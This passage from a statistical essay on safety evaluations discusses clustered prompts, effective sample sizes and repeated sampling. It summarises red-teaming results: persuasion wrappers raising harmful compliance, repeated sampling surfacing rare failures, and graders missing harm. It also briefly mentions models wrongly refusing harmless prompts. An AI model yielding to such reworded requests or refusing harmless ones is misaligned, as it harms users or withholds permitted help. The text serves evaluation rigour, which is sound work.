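The quantity m* is an average cluster size that gives more weight to large clusters. It is the number of responses that share a given response's template, including that response, averaged over all responses. If all clusters are the same size, m* equals the ordinary mean. Otherwise it is larger by a factor of 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. Hemming and colleagues also use cv to adjust trials with unequal clusters.

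Using the ordinary mean can therefore make a test look more precise than it is. Lynn and Gabler warn in *Approximations to *b in the Prediction of Design Effects Due to Clustering* that it can be a poor approximation. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analysed a collection of 946 documents, each with between 3 and 197 sentences. The ordinary mean was 14.84, but m* was 26.37. If ρ were 0.1, the ordinary mean would give a design effect of 2.4 instead of the correct 3.5.

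For a more extreme case, suppose the tester in the running example collects 525 responses to one template and 25 to each of the other 19. The total is still 1,000 and the ordinary mean is still 50 responses per template, but m* is 287.5. With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size falls from 169 to 34. The tester could raise it to 147 by throwing away 500 of the 525 responses. The extra responses lower the effective sample size because a simple average gives one template more than half of the weight. It would be better to calculate each template's failure rate first and then average the 20 rates, which keeps all the data and gives an effective sample size of 149.

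These formulas also assume that a cluster's size is unrelated to its failure rate. That assumption was doubtful in the document collection, because longer documents tended to have a slightly larger share of sentences below the score cutoff. It may be more doubtful in safety testing, where a tester naturally writes more variants of a template that seems close to working.

### Clustered standard errors

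If a test records some failures, the tester can measure the effect of clustering directly from the scores, without estimating ρ first. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences, is

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ].

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_{i,c} is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all the scores. The triple sum covers every pair of different questions within each cluster. If both scores in a pair are above average, or both are below, the product of their differences from s̄ is positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel and the result is close to SE. If the scores within each cluster are identical, the result is the same as treating each cluster as one observation.

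An easier calculation gives almost exactly the same number. For each cluster, add up the differences between its scores and the overall average, and square the total. Add these squares, take the square root and divide by n. Suppose the running example had 10 failures instead of none, all from one template, for an observed rate of 1%. The template with the failures has a total of 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, and each of the other 19 has a total of −0.5. The sum of squares is 95, so the standard error is 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.31 from the ordinary formula.

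If the 10 failures came from ten different templates, the clustered standard error would be 0.22 points, lower than the ordinary standard error. When 10 failures are scattered at random over 20 templates, at least one template usually has two or more. Such an even spread therefore makes the failure rate look less variable than it would be if the failures were independent.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM poses the same school maths questions in several languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

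| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective sample size. This is partly because its clusters are smaller, with about 3 questions per passage compared with DROP's 16, and partly because scores within a cluster are less correlated. Solving the design-effect formula for ρ, the within-cluster correlation, using the ordinary mean cluster size, gives roughly 0.09 for RACE-H, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.54 for DROP. MGSM is probably the closest of the three to a templated safety test, because ten translations of one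 question are much like ten wordings of one template.

A developer shouldn't simply borrow one of these ratios. Kalton and colleagues warn against carrying a design effect from one survey to another, because it combines several features of the original design. One of these is cluster size. DROP's ratio would have been smaller with fewer questions per passage, even with the same passages and model. A design effect also belongs to a particular estimate. *Who Gets Named* points out that when every model answers the same prompts, clustering by prompt makes comparisons between models *more* precise, since a difficult prompt is difficult for all of them. Applying the design effect to such a comparison would correct it in the wrong direction.

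Twenty templates are also too few for a stable estimate of the design effect. Franco, Little and colleagues simulated clustered surveys in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (2018), replacing n with an estimated effective sample size in a range of standard intervals. When they estimated the design effect in the simplest way, every type of interval contained the true proportion less often than it should have. They attributed this mostly to error in the estimated effective sample size, and got better results when they assumed a single value of ρ for the whole population.

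### Why the variance does not settle a zero-failure count

In a test with no failures, the clustered and ordinary standard errors are both zero. Franco and colleagues excluded any simulated sample whose estimated variance was zero.

The tester could take ρ from another source, calculate n_eff, and put it in place of n in (1 − p)^n. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic, because the design effect describes variance, whereas the formula for a clean test gives the probability of one particular outcome. Kaur also advises against calculating an exact binomial interval from n_eff, which is usually not a whole number.

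The heuristic can be far off. For example, two populations of templates could both have a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.1. In the first, about 9% of the templates fail 10.9% of the time and the rest never fail. In the second, about one template in 1,000 always fails and the rest fail 0.9% of the time. A test with 20 templates and 50 responses to each has the same variance and the same effective sample size, 169, in both populations. Putting 169 into the formula gives an 18% chance of a clean test. The true chance is about 15% in the first population and about 0.01% in the second.

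In the first population, a test comes out clean mainly when the tester misses all of the bad templates, which is fairly common with only 20 draws. In the second, almost every template fails occasionally, so 1,000 responses are nearly certain to include a failure. The rare template that always fails accounts for almost all of the variance between templates, but a sample of 20 templates will hardly ever contain it. A bound based on a clean test needs an assumption about the whole distribution of failure rates across templates, because p and ρ fix only its mean and variance.

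## Prompts built from shared templates and paraphrases

How much failure rates vary between templates depends on how testers built the prompts. Writing thousands of harmful requests one at a time is slow, so testers usually write a few hundred and use templates and paraphrases to produce the rest.

### How a few hundred items become thousands of prompts

The simplest way to multiply prompts is to fill slots in a template. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a test set that a non-profit AI consortium built this way. Experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, each naming one hazard, such as "make a bomb". They then put the fragments into 32 templates to form questions, requests and statements. For example, a prompt might ask how to make a bomb, ask whether to make one, or say that the user once made one. This produced 43,090 prompts, or about 59 per fragment.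 The designers concede that the method lacks diversity.

The prompts are also spread very unevenly across the fragments. The hate category has 100 of the 725 fragments but 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts, because some of its templates have a further slot for the name of a protected group. Counts by category and type of user imply that the weighted average cluster size m* is at least 263, compared with an ordinary mean of 59. If all prompts from the same fragment behaved alike, the pooled failure rate would be no more precise than one from about 164 independent trials, far fewer than the 725 fragments. MLCommons avoided part of this problem by grading each category separately and taking the worst grade as the overall result.

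Other sets combine each request with a list of rewordings or attacks. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) started with 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. They rewrote each request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations into five languages. This added 8,800 prompts but no new requests. A tester could inflate any base set this way. Applying 20 attacks to each of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT (by Kaur's count) would produce 6,260 prompts.

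Testers can also use paraphrases, which change a prompt's wording but keep its meaning. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used them to study how models wrongly refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They took 2,000 harmless prompts from existing collections, generated five variants of each, and removed variants that strayed too far from the original or hardly differed from it. The resulting collection, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts.

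MLCommons moved away from fixed templates in its next version. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and a confidential official set, each containing 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts. They could generate some as variants of new "seed" prompts, with or without a language model, as long as the variants were not essentially the same. They also had to give MLCommons the templates they used, which lets it group related prompts.

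The number of seeds matters for AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", which a system earns if at most 0.1% of its responses break the rules. Suppose a system gave 12,000 clean responses. The prompts would have to come from at least 2,995 independently chosen seeds, with at most about four prompts per seed on average, to support an upper bound of 0.1% for new seeds however alike the variants of each seed were. The grade for a single hazard is harder to support, since 1,000 clean responses give a bound of 0.30% even if no two prompts share a seed. AILuminate's grades describe the observed rate and are not meant as upper bounds for new seeds. Ghosh and colleagues list the choice of prompts as a major source of uncertainty, but their published error band covers only mistakes by the automatic scorer, which they consider the larger problem.

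Prompts also cluster by supplier. If prompts from one company are slightly more alike than prompts from different companies, with a ρ of just 0.01, the 12,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones for a claim about what other companies would have written. With three suppliers, the ceiling is 3/0.01, or 300, however many prompts each one writes. A developer who says that a system resists harmful requests in general is probably making a claim that broad, though nobody needs to.

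### Why members of a family get the same answer

Prompts in one family share a request, a frame or both, and the model may be reacting to the shared part. If a model treats anything labelled as fiction as harmless, a film-script template will get it to answer many harmful requests. A model that doesn't recognise a certain chemical as dangerous may answer every wording of a question about it.

Xie and colleagues found that the frame strongly affected compliance. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests, and each of the five persuasion techniques raised that rate by more than 50 percentage points. Some ciphers lowered compliance instead. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, complied with 67% of the plain requests but about 0% when they were written in ASCII codes or either of two simple letter-substitution ciphers. Xie and colleagues explain that most models couldn't understand such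 prompts and often replied with nonsense, which the scoring rule counts as a refusal. A tester who ran only those three versions would have about 1,320 clean responses and an ordinary upper bound of 0.23% on the compliance rate, even though the model complies with two thirds of the same requests in plain English.

Something similar happens in tests of ability. *DiagnosticIQ*, the industrial maintenance benchmark, turns each expert rule into many multiple-choice questions by listing the combinations of sensor readings that would trigger it and varying the wrong answers. One experiment reversed the conditions so that the original answer became wrong, but the leading model still chose it 63% of the time. If a model recognises a rule and recalls its associated action, it will tend to get all the questions from that rule right or all of them wrong.

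### Wrappers crossed with requests

In the running example, each response belongs to only one template family. In many safety sets, though, the tester writes a list of requests and a list of wrappers (templates or attacks that go around a request), then combines every wrapper with every request. Each response then belongs to two clusters, one of responses with the same wrapper and one of responses with the same request.

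We can extend the variance formula to this case. Suppose there are A wrappers and B requests, with one response to each of the AB combinations. Write each score as the overall failure rate plus a deviation for the wrapper, a deviation for the request and a remainder. The variance of the observed failure rate is then

σ²_wrapper/A + σ²_request/B + σ²_remainder/(AB).

If ρ_w is the wrappers' share of the total variance and ρ_r is the requests' share, dividing by the variance for AB independent responses gives

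design effect = 1 + (B − 1)ρ_w + (A − 1)ρ_r.

The factor B − 1 multiplies ρ_w because each response shares its wrapper with B − 1 others. The effective sample size cannot exceed A/ρ_w if the tester adds only requests, or B/ρ_r if the tester adds only wrappers.

SORRY-Bench's published results are detailed enough to estimate ρ_w. GPT-4o's compliance rates for the 20 rewordings run from about 0% to 95%, with an average of 47%. The variance of the 20 rates is about 0.078, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that average is 0.249, which gives a ρ_w of about 0.3. The eleven rewordings that aren't persuasion techniques or ciphers have rates between 26% and 49%, and ρ_w for those alone is about 0.02. The model and the requests are the same in both calculations, so the choice of rewordings alone changes ρ_w by a factor of about fifteen.

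The average rates don't reveal ρ_r, so this estimate of the effective sample size assumes it is 0.2. The full set of 8,800 reworded prompts then has a design effect of about 136 and is worth about 64 independent responses. A tester who clustered only by request would get 1,833. The eleven milder rewordings make up 4,840 prompts and are worth about 410 independent responses. The average for this smaller set can be estimated much more precisely, but it leaves out the persuasion techniques, which were the most effective rewordings.

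This calculation treats the rewordings as a sample from a larger population of rewordings. Xie and colleagues chose their 20 deliberately from earlier studies, and the wrapper term disappears if a claim is limited to those 20.

Crossing also changes what a clean test supports. Suppose the running example's 200 distinct prompts were really ten requests, each placed in all 20 templates. The earlier 1.5% bound for new wordings assumed that the tester drew each template's wordings independently, but here the templates all share the same ten requests. A claim about new requests in the same templates therefore rests on only ten trials, and the bound is 26%.

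To bound the failure rate for new requests in new templates, the tester can pair each of the ten requests with a different template. These ten pairs are independent if the tester chose the templates and requests independently. If the full test has no failures, neither do the ten pairs, so 26% is again a valid bound. A crossed set the size of SORRY-Bench, with no failures in 8,800 responses, would give a bound of 0.68% for new requests with the same rewordings and 13.9% for new requests with new rewordings.

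Crossing templates with requests can still be useful. A template may work on only some requests, and this variation goes into the remainder, which the tester can reduce by trying more combinations. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that different attack templates got past the model's refusals on different requests. A tester who used only one template for every request would have missed many of the failures.

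### Measured correlations

The most careful measurements come from tests of ability, which score right and wrong answers rather than refusals. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by putting new names and numbers into fixed templates. Qiu scored each problem by a small maths model's success rate over 16 attempts. The intraclass correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74.

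Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, changing only the number of templates the problems came from.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were between 13.4 and 13.8 points wide in every row, because the ordinary formula uses only the number of problems. With ten templates, the score varied three and a half times as much as with 100, and the interval missed the true score about half the time. In a comparison of two models on such a test, the choice of templates could easily produce a ten-point gap.

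The standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.5, more than the design effect predicts. With ten problems per template and a ρ of 0.74, the factor should be about 2.8. Qiu traces the difference to the first row of the table. The test of 100 templates used a large part of the 250 available, so its score varied less than it would have with an unlimited supply. When applied to the standard error for independent problems, about 3.4 points, the formula predicts 9.4 points for ten templates, very close to the measured 9.2.

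Even in maths, 0.74 overstates the correlation between single responses to problems from one template, because averaging 16 attempts removes much of the randomness in a model's answers and makes the problems look more alike. The correlation also depends on what the tester counts. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeded, the estimate fell to 0.28 and became much less certain, ranging from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions were included.

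*DiagnosticIQ* has an even higher correlation. Its 6,690 questions come from 118 rules and have an effective sample size of about 130, which implies a ρ of about 0.9.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks systems to fix 500 real faults in 12 open-source software projects, is at the other extreme. Qiu analysed results from 129 systems and found a median correlation within projects of 0.034. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, because each project supplied 20 tasks. Two faults in the same project need different repairs, whereas two versions of a maths template need the same steps with different numbers. Safety prompts that put different words into one template are probably more like the maths problems, but that is a guess based on how they are built.

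The correlation also varies between systems on the same tasks. On SWE-bench, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems, and Qiu concludes that it belongs to a particular pairing of model and benchmark. Attacks may vary in the same way. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues report, techniques that broke one system were often less effective against others. A developer therefore can't assume that an older model's ρ applies to a new one. This limits what Qiu's remedy can do for safety tests, although estimating ρ from separate pilot data brought the ordinary maths intervals close to their intended 95% coverage.

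Fewer measurements exist for harmful outputs. The SORRY-Bench estimates above cover only the wrappers, and GPT-4o complied far too often in that test to resemble a model with a clean record. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) used a statistical model to analyse which attacks succeeded. The analysis gave each prompt its own tendency to succeed, after allowing for the target model, the type of attack and the harmful scenario. These tendencies had a variance of 3.67 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.43 for differences between the study's participants.

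By the usual conversion, prompts account for about half of the remaining variance on that scale. This figure can't be used directly in the design effect, which needs the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes. With the same spread of 3.67, that correlation is about 0.4 if attacks succeed half of the time on average and about 0.1 if they succeed 1% of the time. The clusters in this study are single prompts, not families of paraphrases, so the study shows that some prompts are much more dangerous than others but not how much of that danger remains when a prompt is reworded.

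### When rewording changes the answer

A small change in wording can get a request past a model's refusal when the original wording failed. Across a range of models, Anonto and colleagues found harmless prompts that a model refused even though it accepted others that meant nearly the same thing. One could argue that each paraphrase therefore tests something new, and that treating ten paraphrases as one trial throws away evidence.

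This is a good reason not to assume that ρ is 1. If paraphrases often get different answers, ρ is lower and they add more evidence, which the design effect already takes into account. But a large number of reversals doesn't show that ρ is near zero. For two responses from the same family,

probability that they disagree = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

Two unrelated responses disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so ρ depends on how often paraphrases disagree compared with unrelated prompts. On ParaGuard, for example, GPT-3.5 refused 674 of 10,724 harmless prompts, or 6.3%, so two unrelated prompts would get different treatment about 11.8% of the time. ρ would be about 0.24 if two versions of the same prompt got different treatment 9% of the time, and zero if they did so 11.8% of the time.

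Anonto and colleagues designed their measures to locate inconsistent refusals. For each refused prompt, they find the five most similar accepted prompts in the whole collection and measure how differently the model processes them. This doesn't give the rate of disagreement within a family, and neither do the SORRY-Bench averages. Translating the requests into French raised GPT-4o's compliance rate by only two points, which could mean that it answered nearly every request as before, or that many answers changed in both directions and cancelled out. A researcher would need the individual responses to determine which happened.

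Intuition about correlation is especially unreliable when failures are rare. If one response in a family fails, another fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, that is about 11%, or eleven times the rate for a random prompt. The same ρ removes most of the running example's effective sample size. But a tester who found a harmful answer and reworded the prompt would see the model refuse the new version about 89% of the time, and might well wrongly conclude that paraphrases behave independently.

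ρ also depends on how the tester paraphrases. Changing one adjective will probably give a higher ρ than rebuilding the whole sentence. Varied prompts are therefore useful, but only if the variation affects whether the model complies. Two prompts may look very different and still depend on the same weakness, such as a tendency to accept any user's claim to be a doctor.

### A good fit does not prove a shared source

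So far the clusters have been prompts with a known common origin. Someone who doesn't know the origin could group prompts in some plausible way, calculate ρ, and check whether the design effect predicts how much scores vary. Qiu uses MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems with no record of shared sources, to show how this can mislead.

The problems are labeled by subject and difficulty level, which divide them into 35 groups. Qiu first built tests by drawing 12 of the groups at random and using all of their problems. Given the groups' ρ of 0.40, scores should have varied 3.14 times as much as in tests with a fixed mix of subjects and levels, and they varied 2.87 times as much. Widening the intervals by the design effect raised their coverage from 58% to 95%, which looks like strong evidence that problems in the same group share a hidden source.

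The score varied because some draws contained more hard problems than others. When Qiu kept the mix the same in every test, the ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time with no correction. The design effect describes any grouping that explains some of the variance, even if the members of a group came from different sources. A tester should therefore fix the mix of topics and difficulty first, then calculate ρ for whatever would still change if someone rebuilt the test.

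A tester could easily make the same mistake with SORRY-Bench. Across 56 models, the average compliance rate was only 9% to 11% for the three most-refused topics, which included harassment and sexual crimes, while most models readily gave legal advice. Grouping the requests by topic would therefore give a substantial ρ, and the tester might conclude that the 440 requests provide little more information than 44 independent requests would.

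That would be too pessimistic for a claim about the same 44 topics. Another team following the same plan would again write ten requests for each topic, so differences between topics wouldn't make its result vary. If the team also invented new wrappers, its result would vary because wrappers differ.

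## Repeated samples from a single prompt

Even if a tester writes every prompt from scratch, sending each prompt to the model more than once can produce dependent responses. The running example does this with its 200 wordings. How much information the four extra responses to each wording add depends on how much the chance of failure varies from prompt to prompt.

### One failure probability for each prompt

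Let π be the probability that the model fails on a particular prompt. If the testing software opens a new conversation for each response, the responses to that prompt are like tosses of one biased coin. Someone who knew π would learn nothing about the second response from the first, so the responses are independent given the prompt.

The responses are correlated because the tester doesn't know π. Suppose 2% of the prompts in a population fail half the time and the rest never fail, so that the overall failure rate p is 1%. The first response to a randomly drawn prompt fails with probability 1%. If it fails, the tester knows that the prompt is one of the 2%, and the second response fails with probability 50%.

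Here each prompt is a cluster of its own, so the intraclass correlation is

ρ = Var(π) / [p(1 − p)].

In the example, Var(π) is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049 and p(1 − p) is 0.0099, so ρ is about 0.49. If instead 10% of the prompts each fail 10% of the time, p is still 1% but ρ is only 0.09. For a given failure rate, repeated samples are more correlated when a few prompts fail often than when many prompts fail occasionally.

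### Where the gain from resampling stops

The variance of a single response has two parts, where E stands for the average over the population of prompts:

p(1 − p) = Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)].

The first part comes from the choice of prompt and the second from the model's randomness in answering it. Averaging K responses to each prompt divides only the second part by K, so for N independently drawn prompts Miller gives

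variance of the observed failure rate = (Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)]/K) / N.

In Miller's example, the chance of success on each question, π, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and repeated sampling can cut the variance by at most two-thirds. The variance of π is 1/12, and the average of π(1 − π) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one response per question, the variance is therefore 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, before dividing by the number of questions, N. With K responses per question it is 1/12 + 1/(6K), which is (1 + 2/K)/3 times as large as with one. Six responses cut the variance by five ninths, and the limit is two-thirds because the 1/12 remains however large K is.

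The limit depends on the distribution of π. The table shows how many responses, each to a separately drawn prompt, would give the same precision as K samples from one prompt.

| Failure probabilities in the population | ρ | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 20 | No limit on K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 2% of prompts fail half of the time, the rest never | 0.49 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
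| 10% of prompts fail a tenth of the time, the rest never | 0.09 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11 |

Miller suggests choosing K large enough to make the second part of the variance small compared with the first, since further samples have little effect. For multiple-choice tests with one-word answers, the tester can avoid sampling by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model, which gets the full two-thirds reduction. That doesn't work for harmful answers that run to many words, so safety testers usually have to sample.

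### How often the same prompt gets a different label

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much a model's behaviour varies on a fixed prompt. The study sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four fairly small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

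Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 attempts. A single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all 20 only 92.5% of the time. Larsen concludes that tests with one response per prompt are unreliable.

How often labels change depends partly on the scoring rule. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance, which a two-way rule may treat as the same. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way rule, 17.8% if partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

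Larsen's conclusion is right for a tester who wants to know how a model treats a particular request, but the same results show that repeats are strongly correlated. For Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the requests got the same label all 20 times. Overall agreement was 92.5%, so the majority label must have covered about 77% of the responses to the other requests, on average. Two responses to the same request therefore agreed at least 87% of the time. Two responses to unrelated requests would agree about 71% of the time, since 83.1% of all responses were refusals, 10.9% partial and 5.9% compliant.

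So repeats disagreed at most 13% of the time, compared with 29% for unrelated requests. Extending the earlier formula for disagreement from two labels to three gives a ρ of at least 0.55. At that ρ, any number of repeats of one request would be worth at most about 1.8 responses to different requests. If the running example had the same ρ between repeats, its 1,000 responses would be worth at most about 310 independent ones, before accounting for the shared templates. However, these models complied fairly often, so a model with a clean record could have a very different ρ.

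### Temperature and near-copies

At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always picks the word it gives the highest probability. Repeats should then be identical, which may seem to remove the noise with no drawback.

Miller advises against this, using another example, a true-or-false test with one-word answers. Suppose that at temperature 1 the chance of a correct answer is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the model's randomness but triples the variance across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single response at temperature 1 is also 1/4, so the tester gains no precision and can no longer gain any by resampling.

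Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average is two thirds at temperature 1 and three quarters at temperature 0. In a safety test, lowering the temperature could hide failures. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer 10% of the time on every prompt, its failure rate would be zero at temperature 0. With longer answers, temperature 0 doesn't always produce the most likely response, but a response that is rare at temperature 1 probably won't appear at temperature 0.

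Greedy repeats are often nearly identical, but not exactly. Larsen compared the texts of the five responses to each request at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text all five times for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding in the computer's arithmetic. A server handles many requests at once, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *GYROval* cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 greedy runs of a large model produced 80 different texts. When the company made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 runs were identical.

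Other differences came from the grader. Even when all five greedy responses to a request were identical, Larsen's grader labelled them inconsistently for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The grader therefore accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 appeared to change its behaviour at temperature 0. It ran at temperature 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

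Raising the temperature makes repeats less alike. Between 5% and 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. A higher temperature doesn't necessarily make failures more common. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. But Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature 1, and suggests that the responses may have become too incoherent to be useful. If users will run the model at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 measures the wrong failure rate, and neither study gives a reliable way to convert between the two rates.

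The two studies also differ on how many samples to take. Larsen recommends one at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* took fewer at higher temperatures in its main comparison, with 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Larsen wants to find the label a prompt usually gets, which takes more samples when the answers vary more. The other study's sample sizes are meant to reveal occasional failures at least once, on the expectation that this takes fewer attempts at higher temperatures.

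### What happens when every response counts as a trial

*Who Gets Named*, the study whose 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407, shows how repeats can change a conclusion. It included nine questions in both English and a local language, with 20 responses to each version. Models named an individual person in 66 of the 180 English responses and 28 of the 180 responses to the translations. Treating all 360 responses as independent gives a p-value of 0.0000073, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the language had no effect. Correcting for the shared prompts raises it to 0.074. The study concludes that nine questions are too few to settle whether the language affects how often models name a person.

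The 20 responses to each prompt came from four models, with five from each. Disagreements between models lower the correlation, so 20 responses from one model would probably have been worth even less.

The inflation was more extreme in *GYROval*, whose 225 scenarios could have been counted as 6,750 observations. At temperature 0, the median ρ between repeats of a scenario was 0.985. The median effective sample size was 227, so for the typical model, all the repeats together added about as much information as two extra scenarios. The effective sample size ranged from 214 to 296 and was lowest for models that gave no usable answer to some scenarios.

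Neither study tested safety, but the same arithmetic would apply to a safety test. If such a test had this design and no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.04% with 6,750 independent trials. With 225, it would be 1.3%, about 30 times higher.

### When the grader repeats its mistakes

Repeated responses usually go to the same grader, which may make the same mistake every time. Suppose a grader misses 20% of harmful responses and a prompt produces five of them. If the errors are independent, the grader misses all five with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%. But if the grader misses them because it doesn't recognise a certain kind of harm, it may well miss all five, and the probability is closer to 20%.

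Asking the grader to score each response several times and taking a majority vote helps much less than one might expect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* collected 52,500 ratings from seven open models, which checked whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, and found that ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation between ratings of the same item, measured separately for correct and incorrect answers, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on these questions and had no clear relation to model size. On a harder set of questions the correlation was sometimes lower, but even unlimited ratings would not have been worth more than about three independent ones in any setting.

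The same work simulated majority votes among ten ratings. With independent ratings, the vote classified 99.6% of items correctly, compared with 86.3% for a single rating. At a correlation of 0.5, the vote's accuracy fell to 88.5%, and at 0.9 it was no better than a single rating's. A standard model that estimated error rates from the ratings alone and assumed independence underestimated the graders' total error rate in all 42 settings, because under that assumption consistent ratings indicate accuracy.

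These ratings concern correct answers, not harm, and graders may find harm easier or harder to judge. Judging by Larsen's data, though, the choice of grader does matter in safety tests. Two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same responses from two of the tested models and agreed 89.1% of the time. But of the 2,915 responses that Claude labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 940 as refusals. One grader could therefore find no failures in a set of responses where the other finds many. Adding a second grader with different weaknesses is probably more useful than running the first one again.

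### The case for repeated sampling

The argument for repeating prompts, despite the apparent waste of effort, is that one response per prompt will nearly always miss a rare failure, and that rare failures matter for models with millions of users.

Even five responses are far too few to rule out such failures on any given prompt. If all five are clean, the 95% upper bound on that prompt's failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. In the running example, the average failure rate over the 200 tested wordings is at most 0.30%, but an individual wording could still fail often. The tester would need about 3,000 clean responses to a single wording to bring its bound down to 0.1%.

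In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many samples it takes to get the first unsafe response to a prompt. If the samples are independent and each is unsafe with probability π, the first unsafe response takes 1/π samples on average. If that probability is one in a million, the average is a million samples, but a tester might be able to draw only ten. If all ten are safe, the tester knows only that the first unsafe response takes more than ten samples, not that the prompt is safe. Similarly, medical researchers record that patients still alive at the end of a study survived at least that long.

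Waits this long occur in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the 313 requests in StrongREJECT to five open models, without jailbreaks. They took one greedy response to each request and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
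|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some requests drew a harmful response only after 10,000 or more samples. A tester who saw only the greedy responses would have rated Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as equally safe, although the share of requests that eventually drew a harmful response was about ten percentage points higher for Llama. Angell and colleagues point out that if users send a million such queries a day, a failure probability of one in a million leads to an average of one harmful response daily.

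The right-hand column, like the count of flagged prompts for Claude 2, is not a failure rate per response. It is also sensitive to grading mistakes. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful would flag about 63% of the requests to a model that never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders make mistakes. However, Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms aren't the main explanation for Llama's 74%, unless the grader makes them much more often on Llama's responses.

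Larsen's data show that repeated attempts can also help an attacker. Among the 454 combinations of model and request that produced at least one compliant response in 20 attempts, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. Because this median excludes combinations that never produced compliance, it is weak evidence about the rarest failures. It does show that many of the observed failures came from requests with a high failure probability, where repeats are most correlated.

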